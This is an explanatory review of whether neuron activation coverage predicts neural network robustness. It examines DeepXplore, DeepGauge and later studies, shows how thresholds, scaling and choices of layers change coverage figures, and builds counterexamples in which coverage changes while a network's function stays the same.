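# Does neuron activation coverage predict a network's robustness to distribution shift and adversarial inputs?

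## What neuron coverage is and why it was expected to predict robustness

Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's neurons (its small computing units) that at least one input in a set of test inputs activates above a chosen threshold. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *DeepXplore* as a counterpart to code coverage, which software engineers had used for decades to measure how much of a program their tests run. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on this kind of testing in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They link a dip in the number of papers in 2021 to growing doubts about the measures. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same family of measures to language models. Although neuron coverage was introduced to measure tests, many researchers came to expect that a network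 with high coverage would keep working on unusual or hostile inputs.

### Neurons, shifts and attacks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most relevant activation function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either off, with an output of exactly zero, or on, with a positive output, so it is natural to count the neurons that are on. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as designed mainly for ReLU networks, though easy to adapt to others. Most of the networks in this literature are classifiers, whose last layer gives each possible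 label a score. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on a collection of labelled examples.

A trained network usually does well on new data from the same source as its training data, which are called in-distribution data. Data from a different source are out-of-distribution, and the difference between the two is a distribution shift. For example, a distribution shift occurs when a network trained on photographs of roads at noon is given photographs of roads at dusk.

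An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make the network give a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack, calculates whether making each pixel of an image brighter or darker would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that the network gets wrong. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial inputs generated against it, with their correct labels.

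Robustness is how well a network keeps its accuracy under a stated shift or attack. The shift or attack has to be stated because a network that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail on foggy images. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition for a single input, under which the network is robust at that input if every other input within a given distance gets the same label. The paper notes that methods for proving this did not scale to the large networks of the time. Researchers therefore mostly try particular attacks and count the errors.

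### The analogy with code

Code coverage is the percentage of a program's statements, branches or finer units that run during testing. A test cannot expose a bug in a line it never executes, but a line may still be faulty even if tests execute it.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program whose bug appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. Random testing will almost never hit that value, but a coverage report would show that one block of code had never run. They compare neurons to program statements because each transforms the output of earlier ones. Networks have no explicit branches, but a neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the neurons after it, because its outgoing weights are multiplied by zero. If no test activates that neuron, the tests can't reveal any errors that training left in those weights.

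DeepXplore gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. If one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the two together push the network towards "car", it would classify a clown's face as a car, and ordinary test pictures would be unlikely to reveal the error. This example depends on a combination of neurons, although coverage counts them one at a time. The paper also reports a real failure of this sort, in which a self-driving network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly steered left on one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

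### The definition, and a misprint

Write $N$ for the set of neurons, $T$ for the test suite (the inputs on which coverage is measured), $out(n, x)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ for the activation threshold. Neuron coverage is the number of neurons whose highest output over the whole suite exceeds $t$, divided by the number of all neurons:

$$NC(T, t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \max_{x \in T} out(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

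Adding an input can therefore never lower coverage, and the order of the inputs does not affect it. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) treats both properties as core principles of any coverage criterion and criticises a newer measure for lacking them.

The formula that Pei and colleagues print is different and, taken literally, wrong. It counts the neurons for which $out(n, x) > t$ holds *for all* $x$ in $T$, but their description of the experiments counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds 0.75 for at least one input. Their results also contradict the formula. Ten random test images of handwritten digits covered 32.7% of the neurons in their smallest digit classifier, and the complete test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%. Under the "for all" reading, adding the remaining images could not have raised coverage.

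The misprint recurs in *CAGFuzz* (2019), *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (Piat, Fadili and Jurie, 2023). Other papers state the definition correctly in words. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), for example, requires every neuron to be activated by at least one test input.

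A network with four neurons and a suite of two inputs is enough to show the calculation.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Share above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Input B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Highest output | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 3/4 |

At $t = 0$ the suite's coverage is 3/4, since only neuron 4 stays off throughout. The misprinted formula would give 1/4, because neuron 1 is the only one that both inputs activate. (The threshold matters a good deal: at $t = 0.5$ the coverage falls to 2/4.)

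The 2/4 beside each input is its activation density, the share of neurons it activates. Density and coverage can differ widely. Four inputs that each activate a different neuron have a density of 1/4 each and a joint coverage of 4/4. A thousand inputs that all activate the same two neurons have a joint coverage of only 2/4. The two numbers are equal for a suite of one input, which probably explains why authors confuse them. Pei and colleagues illustrate coverage with one picture of a red car that activates five of eight neurons, for a value of 0.625. *NCCR* (2025) describes neuron coverage as the ratio for a single example, which is density.

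### Four separate claims

Coverage depends on a network and a set of inputs, and researchers have varied each of these while still calling the measure "coverage". As a result, at least four different claims share the same name. They need different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim closest to the original one about software is that, for a given network, test suites with higher coverage find more failures. Guo and colleagues describe this as the assumption behind coverage-guided test generation, in which a tool repeatedly alters inputs to activate neurons that earlier tests didn't. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise call it an implicit assumption that raising coverage improves a test suite. They add that researchers have questioned whether code coverage correlates with finding defects even in ordinary programs. To test the claim, one would build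 many suites for one network, measure each suite's coverage, count the network's wrong answers on it, and compute the rank correlation between the two, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely they put the suites in the same order. The suites must be the same size because adding inputs can never lower coverage or the number of failures, so with unequal suites the two would rise together even if coverage didn't help predict failures.

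A different claim is that, when networks are tested on the same inputs, those with higher coverage are more robust. Before testing this claim, Dong and colleagues wrote that they expected a better-tested network, meaning one with higher coverage, "is more likely to be robust". *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) suggests that developers choosing between networks for the same task favour the one that reaches high coverage on most metrics.

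Software tests that reach more code expose more bugs, which programmers then fix, but measuring a network's coverage doesn't fix anything in the network. Dong and colleagues point out that developers typically improve a network by retraining it on the test inputs, and that nobody had established that retraining works better with higher-coverage inputs. Evidence that coverage predicts robustness would come from measuring many trained networks on the same inputs at the same threshold and comparing their coverage with their accuracy under a stated attack or shift. The networks should also be alike in size and design, because otherwise the comparison may only show that some designs have both more active neurons and better accuracy.

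Another claim is that training for coverage improves robustness. Piat and colleagues report the argument that ReLU leaves parts of a network unused during training and that adversarial attacks exploit those parts. They trace the suggestion to *DeepXplore*, although *DeepXplore* discusses the coverage of test inputs, not training data. This claim is causal, so a correlation across existing networks cannot settle it. Testing it requires training the same design twice, with and without pressure towards higher coverage, and attacking both versions. Adversarial training, the standard defence, is a sensible comparison, because a method that beats ordinary training but falls far short of adversarial training has limited use.

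The last claim concerns single inputs: one that produces unfamiliar activations is likely to be misclassified. It is the idea behind a measure with the confusingly similar name of neuron activation coverage (NAC), which scores how densely the training data fill each neuron's range of states. Guo and colleagues give its rationale as the expectation that states which in-distribution data rarely produce go together with errors on out-of-distribution data. To check this, one scores individual inputs and sees whether the unfamiliar ones are wrong more often. A positive result would give a warning about particular inputs, which is valuable, but it would not by itself rank one network above another. (NAC has a second version that does try to grade whole networks, and that version needs evidence of its own.)

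### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet), steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. They first compared neuron coverage with code coverage by running ten random test inputs through each network and measuring the share of Python code lines that ran and the neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75.

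| Task | Lines of code run | Neuron coverage, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Steering | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| PDF malware | 100% | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Android malware | 100% | 16.8%, 10%, 28.6% |

Code coverage is useless for testing neural networks because every input runs through the same few lines of arithmetic, and only the computed values differ. Neuron coverage could at least distinguish a sparse test suite from a more thorough one. The table shows that full neuron coverage is harder to reach than full code coverage, but it includes no failures or attacks, so it doesn't show whether neuron coverage is informative about errors.

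A second experiment tested whether coverage responds to the variety of the inputs. It used LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, to compare 100 pairs of images with the same label and 100 pairs with different labels. Each image activated about 84 neurons, or roughly 31% of the network. Images of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 45.9. Subtracting the shared neurons shows that two different digits together cover about 121 neurons (45%), compared with 94 (35%) for two images of the same digit. Coverage therefore increases with variety, at least the kind that labels already record. This makes it more plausible that high-coverage tests are good tests, but it doesn't show whether the network withstands a distribution shift or an attack.

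The evidence most closely tied to finding failures comes from the DeepXplore tool. It starts from an unlabelled image on which several networks agree, then picks one of the networks at random and a neuron that no earlier test has activated. It changes the image in small steps that lower the chosen network's confidence in the agreed label, keep the other networks' confidence high, and raise the chosen neuron's output. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image by hand. Starting from 2,000 images or files per network, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. However, the search aims directly at disagreement and would find many even without trying to activate new neurons.

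Pei and colleagues also ran the tool three times on 2,000 digit images with the coverage term switched off. Switching it on raised coverage by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and the number of disagreements fell each time, from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680, and from 734 to 658. Pei and colleagues argue that the raw count is a poor measure because tiny variations on one failing image inflate it, and that the aim was diversity, which did rise (from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run). This argument has some merit, but they measured diversity as the average distance between each generated image and the image it started from. The tool could only lighten or darken the whole picture in this experiment, so a greater distance mostly means a bigger change in brightness and does not establish that the failures had more varied causes. The founding paper's one controlled comparison is therefore mild evidence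 against the claim that higher-coverage tests find more failures, and it leaves unclear whether the failures are more varied.

Another of its results gives some reason to doubt that attacks work by reaching unused neurons. At equal numbers of inputs, DeepXplore's tests covered 34.4% more neurons on average than randomly chosen test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial ones, so adversarial inputs covered about as much of the network as ordinary data. Pei and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming of adversarial testing, which by their figure covers only 52.3% of a system's logic. It also means that an attack can succeed without notably raising coverage, though adversarial inputs might still activate different neurons, or the same ones in unusual combinations.

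Finally, the retraining result is the one most likely to suggest a link between coverage and robustness. Pei and colleagues took three digit classifiers trained on 60,000 images, added 100 of DeepXplore's error-causing images, labelled by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images. This is a real gain from very few images, but they report classification accuracy without naming a distribution shift or attack under which it was measured. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because DeepXplore's images differ from the others both in the neurons they activate and in having been selected to make networks disagree. Pei and colleagues didn't retrain on images generated with the coverage term switched off.

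None of these experiments measures robustness as defined above, and Pei and colleagues did not claim that coverage predicts it. They warned that high coverage alone may not expose many errors, which is why their tool also searches for inputs on which networks disagree. The 2019 magazine version of *DeepXplore* adds that the search does not guarantee that errors are absent.

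## How the threshold, scaling and choice of layers change the result

Pei and colleagues used three activation thresholds in *DeepXplore*. They set $t$ to 0 when generating tests, to 0.25 when checking whether the coverage term made those tests more varied, and to 0.75 when comparing neuron coverage with code coverage. They also rescaled the outputs of some networks before applying the threshold. Each of these choices changes the measured coverage, so a figure such as 60%, or a ranking of networks by coverage, has no definite meaning unless the reader knows the threshold, the scaling, the layers counted and the inputs used.

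### Scaling

In the four-neuron example, the highest outputs over the two inputs were 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. At $t = 0.75$ only neuron 1 counts as covered, and the coverage is 1/4. Now suppose that the four neurons form one layer $L$ and apply the formula that Pei and colleagues use, which stretches each input's outputs within a layer to run from 0 to 1:

$$out'(n, x) = \frac{out(n, x) - \min_{m \in L} out(m, x)}{\max_{m \in L} out(m, x) - \min_{m \in L} out(m, x)}$$

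| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, scaled | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Input B, scaled | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest scaled output | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Coverage is now 2/4. Neuron 2 counts as covered because it was the strongest neuron in its layer on input B, even though its raw output never exceeded 0.6.

Scaling is useful because layers produce values in different ranges, so a threshold of 0.75 might be trivial to reach in one layer and impossible in another. But after scaling, whether a neuron counts as covered depends on the other outputs in its layer for the same input. Every input then covers at least one neuron in every layer, however small the outputs are, unless they are all equal. One extreme neuron can also push the others below the threshold. If the layer had a fifth neuron with an output of 9 on input A, neuron 1 would scale to 0.1 and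 no longer count, even though its output was still 0.9.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, objected to this scaling because the same scaled value, such as 0.3, stands for different raw outputs on different inputs. They also objected to using one threshold for every neuron, because they found that some neurons' outputs varied little around a high average and others' varied widely around a low one. In an extreme case, one neuron's output might always lie between 5.0 and 5.2 and another's between 0 and 0.1. At any threshold between 0.1 and 5, every input would cover the first neuron and none would cover the second, so neither would help to distinguish a good test suite from a bad one. On digits and ImageNet photographs, Ma and colleagues found almost the same neuron coverage for the original test images as for the adversarial data at every threshold they used (0, 0.2, 0.5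 and 0.75).

### The threshold

Harel-Canada and colleagues provide the most useful baselines. Before altering any image, they measured coverage on eight networks at the same four thresholds, using suites of 100 images balanced across classes and scaling the outputs by layer. The first four networks in the table classify digits, the next two classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, and the last two steer a car.

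| Network | Neurons | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.2$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | 478 | 96.09% | 61.21% | 15.01% | 4.33% |
| FCNet10 | 3,206 | 78.52% | 16.79% | 3.70% | 0.89% |
| Conv1DNet | 35,410 | 68.08% | 12.67% | 1.26% | 0.48% |
| Conv2DNet | 15,230 | 94.96% | 23.89% | 6.66% | 1.23% |
| ResNet56 | 532,490 | 95.07% | 26.87% | 5.42% | 1.29% |
| DenseNet121 | 563,210 | 96.46% | 12.88% | 1.20% | 0.16% |
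| DAVE2 | 82,669 | 78.11% | 13.32% | 2.45% | 0.72% |
| DAVE2-N | 82,669 | 77.57% | 14.69% | 2.54% | 0.46% |
| Average | | 85.61% | 22.79% | 4.78% | 1.20% |

The average coverage falls from 85.61% to 1.20% with no change in the networks or the images. The order of the networks changes too. DenseNet121 has the highest coverage at $t = 0$ and the lowest at 0.5 and 0.75. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.31, but it rises to 0.96 without DenseNet121. The networks differ in size and task, so the table is not a fair comparison between them. But it does show that a claim such as "the higher-coverage network is more robust" can refer to opposite networks at two thresholds that researchers commonly use.

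Coverage discriminates poorly at both ends of the threshold range. At $t = 0$, four of the eight networks have coverage within 1.5 percentage points of each other and can gain at most about five more points. Even when Harel-Canada and colleagues altered the images specifically to spread activity over more neurons, DenseNet121's coverage at $t = 0$ rose by an average of only 0.04% of its starting value. At $t = 0.75$, so few neurons count as covered that a handful more or fewer makes a large relative difference. FCNet5's coverage of 4.33%, for example, is about 21 neurons. Its largest relative increase was 172%, which brought it to just under 12%.

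The threshold can determine whether coverage rises or falls. When Harel-Canada and colleagues applied the same kind of alteration to the images for DAVE2, average coverage rose by 10% of its starting value at $t = 0$ and by 4% at 0.2, but fell by 6% at 0.5 and by 16% at 0.75. The alteration pulls the neurons in a layer towards their average output, which probably activates quiet neurons but leaves fewer with outputs well above the rest. Partly for these reasons, Harel-Canada and colleagues plot most of their results at $t = 0.2$, which is a sensible compromise. However, the correlations they computed between coverage and attack success still change sign with the threshold for some networks.

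### Saturation and the size of the suite

Because adding inputs can never lower coverage, a large enough suite will cover nearly every neuron that can activate at all. Suppose that neuron $n$ activates on a share $p_n$ of inputs and that the test inputs are independent draws from the same source. The chance that a suite of $s$ inputs covers the neuron is one minus the chance that every input misses it:

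$$1 - (1 - p_n)^s$$

The expected coverage is the average, over all neurons, of the probability that at least one input activates the neuron. For a neuron that activates on 1% of inputs, this probability is 9.6% with 10 inputs, 63.4% with 100, and $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%, with 500. With 500 inputs, coverage therefore no longer separates neurons that activate rarely from neurons that activate all the time.

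The number of test inputs can also reverse a comparison between networks. For example, one network might have neurons that each activate on 1% of inputs, while another has half its neurons each activating on 50% of inputs and the rest never activating. With 10 inputs, the expected coverage is about 10% for the first network and 50% for the second. With 500 inputs, it is about 99% for the first and still about 50% for the second. The two are equal at around 69 inputs.

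In *DeepXplore*, at $t = 0.75$, LeNet-5 had the lowest coverage of the three digit classifiers with ten test images but the highest with all 10,000. With the full set, it reached 83.6%, compared with 76.4% for LeNet-4 and 57.7% for LeNet-1. On the PDF malware task, ten files covered less than 20% of each network, but Pei and colleagues report that the complete test set covered 100%.

At low thresholds, coverage can saturate after very few inputs. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which introduced a tool that searches for inputs with new activation patterns, cites a result in which 25 random digit images gave close to 100% neuron coverage. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), two corner-case inputs fully cover LeNet-1 while many more such inputs remain to be found, so full coverage is a poor signal to stop testing.

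The same paper gives an average neuron coverage of 30.5% for ten random inputs on three networks, with the note "threshold used is 0". That is exactly the mean of the three values Pei and colleagues measured on digits at a threshold of 0.75, so the stated threshold is probably a mistake. A reader who believed it would think that coverage at $t = 0$ saturates far more slowly than it does.

The simplest remedy is to compare only suites of equal size. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) did this with suites of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs. It found a similar relationship between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs at each size, though it was clearer in the larger suites. So the exact size may not matter much for that kind of comparison, as long as all the suites being compared are the same size.

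Another remedy is to record how often each neuron activates. DNNCov, a tool by Usman and colleagues, counts the inputs that cover each neuron and reports the minimum, maximum, average and spread of those counts. Two test suites with the same total coverage can differ greatly on these figures. For example, one suite might activate a neuron once in 1,000 inputs and the other 600 times, but under plain coverage the neuron would count as covered in both.

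### What counts as a neuron

Most image networks are largely convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one output at each position. One can count the filter as one neuron or count each position as a separate neuron.

Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in their basic DAVE-2 steering network, while Harel-Canada and colleagues, who took the network from *DeepXplore*, count 82,669, or 53 times as many. The difference is almost certainly that the first count has one neuron per filter and the second has one per position in a filter's output. At $t = 0.75$, ten images covered 2.5% of the network on the first count (about 39 neurons), and 100 images covered 0.72% on the second (about 595). The larger suite got less than a third of the coverage despite activating about fifteen times as many "neurons".

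Treating a filter as one neuron requires a further rule for when it is active. Guo and colleagues describe filter coverage, which counts a filter as active if more than half of its positions have positive outputs. Suppose a filter has 100 positions, and 30 are positive on some input. If each position counts as a neuron, the input covers 30 of 100 neurons. If the whole filter counts as one neuron, the input does not cover it under the majority rule, but does under a rule that requires only one positive position.

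Coverage also depends on which layers are counted. *DeepXplore* reports reaching 100% neuron coverage on all fifteen networks within minutes, starting from as few as nine images of digits. However, for the image and driving networks, Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers (those in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer) because some neurons there were very hard to activate. These layers usually come last and combine what the earlier ones have detected, so they matter a good deal to the network's answer. Even when every layer is included, a single total weights each layer by its size. A test suite that covers all 9,000 neurons of one layer and none of the 100 in another still scores 98.9%.

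A threshold of zero also depends on the activation function. It makes sense for ReLU, where an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. The sigmoid function, an older alternative, always gives a value strictly between 0 and 1, so a single input covers every sigmoid neuron at $t = 0$. Scaling hardly helps, because it sets the weakest neuron in each layer to 0 and leaves all the others above it. Other functions, such as GELU, give small negative values in place of most of ReLU's zeros. Neurons with those values count as inactive at $t = 0$, but they still influence the next layer, so the original reason for calling them untested no longer applies. (Transformers, the networks behind language models, raise the further question of which of their many internal values to call neurons.)

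### The DeepGauge criteria

Ma and colleagues tried to avoid a shared threshold by giving each neuron its own reference range. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of every neuron, $low_n$ and $high_n$. They call the interval between them the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Three criteria use these ranges:

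- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections. It is the number of sections that at least one test input hits, divided by $k$ times the number of neurons.
- *Neuron boundary coverage* counts the neurons that some input pushes above $high_n$, adds those that some input pushes below $low_n$, and divides by twice the number of neurons.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the neurons that go above $high_n$ and divides by the number of neurons. It is the closest to ordinary neuron coverage, with a separate threshold for each neuron.

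A fourth criterion, *top-k neuron coverage*, needs no training data. It is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one input.

Suppose that in the four-neuron example the training data gave every neuron a range from 0 to 0.8. With $k = 2$, the sections run from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.8. Neuron 2 hits both sections, since its outputs were 0 and 0.6. The other three hit only the lower section. Neuron 1's output of 0.9 hits neither section because it lies outside the range. The same two inputs then produce the following values.

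| Criterion | Setting in place of $t$ | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | Number of sections $k$, and the training range | 5/8 at $k = 2$ |
| Boundary | Training minimum and maximum, with an optional margin | 1/8 |
| Strong activation | Training maximum, with an optional margin | 1/4 |
| Top-k | Number of neurons $k$ per layer | 2/4 at $k = 1$, 3/4 at $k = 2$ |

Neuron 4, which never activates, still contributes to k-multisection coverage because zero is within its range. Top-1 coverage is 2/4, the same as scaled neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, partly because a high threshold after scaling selects the neurons whose output is close to the strongest in their layer.

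These criteria replace one arbitrary setting with others, and the results depend just as heavily on the new settings. On LeNet-5, the 10,000 digit test images reached 68.5% k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections and 37.2% with 10,000 sections. When Ma and colleagues widened the training range by half a standard deviation of each neuron's output, LeNet-4's strong activation coverage fell from 13.5% to 1.4%. Widening it by a full standard deviation reduced coverage to 0.7%. Top-k coverage on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, rose from 58.8% at $k = 1$ to 81.6% at $k = 3$.

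Each criterion also has its own ceiling. One input can hit at most one section per neuron, so with 10,000 sections, the 5,000 ImageNet photographs in the original test suite could reach at most 50% k-multisection coverage. They reached 13.5% on VGG-19 and 22.8% on ResNet-50. Boundary coverage has a ceiling of about 50% in layers that use ReLU, because a neuron that outputs zero on some training input can never output less. Ma and colleagues likewise suggest that ReLU is why strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage.

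A related measure counts the distinct patterns of top-k neurons across all layers. On ImageNet, the original 5,000 photographs gave 4,999 patterns in both networks, even at $k = 1$, so the measure did little more than count the images.

Ma and colleagues argue that their criteria help indicate how well tests detect defects, because coverage rose when they added adversarial images. But they added each adversarial set to the original test set, which doubled the number of inputs, and they report no comparison with the same number of extra ordinary images. The k-multisection results look much like an effect of the larger test set. On LeNet-4, with 10,000 sections, coverage rose from 39.7% to between 49.7% and 52.3% with all four attacks. The boundary coverage results are more convincing, and show that some attacks push neurons outside their training range while others succeed with hardly any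 such effect. On ResNet-50, boundary coverage rose from 4.1% to 11.5% with the basic iterative method, to 6.9% with the fast gradient sign method, and to only 4.7% with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes.

In *DeepGauge*, all 10,000 digit test images reached only 9.1% boundary coverage on LeNet-4, and no attack brought it above 16.2%. These figures don't support the claim in *TensorFuzz* that a few examples are enough to reach full boundary coverage.

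Papers also use the names of these measures inconsistently. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* uses "neuron boundary coverage" for a version with upper bounds only, which Ma and colleagues call "strong neuron activation coverage". *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to label first, calls ordinary neuron coverage "neuron activation coverage" and writes its threshold as $k$. Since 2023, "neuron activation coverage" has also been the name of a density-based measure, NAC, which has its own settings.

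### Measures without a threshold, and current practice

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that classifying a neuron's continuous output as "active" or "inactive" discards most of the information, including where its outputs cluster. The paper proposes NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold. NLC measures how widely each neuron's outputs vary across the test suite and how the neurons in a layer vary together, then sums the results over all layers.

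Kim and colleagues accept the criticism of thresholds but show what is lost without them. A threshold, though crude, guarantees that coverage has a known maximum and never falls as tests are added. Variance can fall. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC avoids this by updating its value only when the bigger test suite increases it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test set 20 times, the lowest value for one network was 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the total barely reflects the other layers.

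Researchers have not settled on a standard way to measure coverage. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues lists 48 criteria for feedforward networks, which include ordinary image classifiers. It marks only boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and NLC as having no settings for the user to choose, although *DeepGauge* tried three margins for the first two. About a third of the 48 criteria deal with individual neurons, and most of the others look at whole layers or at paths through several layers. The survey gives 0.5 and 0.75 as example thresholds for ordinary neuron coverage, and average coverage in the baselines above was under 5% at both. Some newer measures have no upper limit and produce raw values instead of percentages, which makes networks even harder to compare. Guo and colleagues call for more standardised evaluation.

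### What a study has to report

For somebody else to interpret or reproduce a coverage figure, a study needs to state at least the following:

- The exact formula and the value of every setting in it, since the name of a criterion does not identify it. Results at several thresholds are better than one, because they reveal whether a ranking of suites or networks survives the change.
- Whether the outputs are raw or scaled. If they are scaled, the study should say whether the minimum and maximum come from each input, the whole suite or the training data.
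- Which layers it includes, whether it takes outputs before or after the activation function, and whether a convolutional filter counts as one neuron or many. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate figure for each layer. The drawback is that two suites may then have no clear order, if one covers more of an early layer and the other more of a late one.
- The number of test inputs, where they come from and how many belong to each class.
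- For criteria based on training ranges, which training data set the ranges. More training data can only widen a neuron's range, so it tends to lower boundary coverage even if the network and the tests stay the same.

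## Conceptual objections and constructed counterexamples

Neuron activation coverage alone cannot determine a network's robustness at any activation threshold. Changing a few weights can give a network almost any coverage without changing its answer to any input. Other changes can make a network far less robust without changing the coverage of its hidden layers (those between the input and the output). These constructions leave open whether coverage and robustness are correlated in the networks that people train in practice.

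### Adding neurons

Suppose the four neurons of the earlier example are a network's only hidden layer. With inputs A and B and raw outputs, coverage at $t = 0$ is 3/4. Adding four neurons whose incoming weights are zero and whose constant is −1 lowers coverage to 3/8, because ReLU turns −1 into 0 and the new neurons are dead, meaning they never activate.

If we instead add four neurons with a constant of +1, so that they always output 1, and set their outgoing weights to zero, coverage rises to 7/8.

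The dead neurons contribute nothing to the next layer because their output is zero, and the always-active ones contribute nothing because their outgoing weights are zero. The network's output therefore stays the same on every input, and so does its accuracy under every distribution shift and every attack on its inputs. This includes attacks such as projected gradient descent, since the gradient they follow depends only on how the network's output varies with its input.

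In general, if $C$ of a network's $N$ neurons are covered, adding $d$ dead and $a$ always-active neurons gives a coverage of

$$\frac{C + a}{N + d + a}$$

Coverage can equal any fraction $p/q$ strictly between 0 and 1. If $m$ is a whole number large enough that neither $a = mp - C$ nor $d = m(q - p) - (N - C)$ is negative, the formula gives $mp/mq = p/q$. In the example, adding two dead neurons lowers coverage to 50%, and adding 96 always-active ones instead raises it to 99%.

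Excluding neurons that have no influence on the output does not solve the problem, because the remaining neurons can be split. Neuron 1 can be replaced with five copies that have the same incoming weights and bias, with each outgoing weight divided by five. The copies' contributions add up to the original neuron's, and coverage is again 7/8, this time with no useless neurons. Splitting neuron 4 in the same way instead gives 3/8.

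Splitting neurons also affects the claim that higher-coverage test suites find more failures. Suppose inputs A and B each activate two of the original network's four neurons. Splitting neuron 3 in two gives A coverage of 3/5 and B coverage of 2/5, while splitting neuron 2 instead gives A 2/5 and B 3/5. All three versions of the network produce the same outputs for A and B.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, made changes of this kind to trained digit classifiers with 1,024 hidden neurons. Adding useless neurons, duplicating neurons or rescaling them made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, but not to noise in the images. The increase was smaller for duplicated neurons, where the noise partly averages out. These changes are counterexamples for robustness to shifts and attacks on the inputs, but would not be if "robustness" meant tolerance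 of errors in the stored weights.

### Rescaling neurons

Multiply neuron 1's incoming weights and constant by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10. For any positive factor $\alpha$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so an outgoing weight $v$ delivers the same amount to the next layer as before:

$$\frac{v}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

The function is unchanged, but the outputs within the layer now look different.

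| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, raw | 9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Input B, raw | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Input A, scaled | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Input B, scaled | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest scaled output | 1 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0 |

Scaled coverage at $t = 0.75$ falls from 2/4 to 1/4. Neuron 2 still outputs 0.6 on input B, but it is no longer the strongest neuron in its layer.

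Using raw outputs doesn't help when the threshold is positive. Multiplying all four neurons' outputs by 10 in the same way raises raw coverage at 0.75 from 1/4 to 3/4, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to zero. Rescaling doesn't change raw coverage at $t = 0$, because positive outputs stay positive. It doesn't change k-multisection coverage either, because each neuron's training range scales with its outputs. But splitting neurons changes both. NeuraL Coverage has no threshold, but it still depends on scale, because multiplying a neuron's outputs by 10 multiplies their variance by 100.

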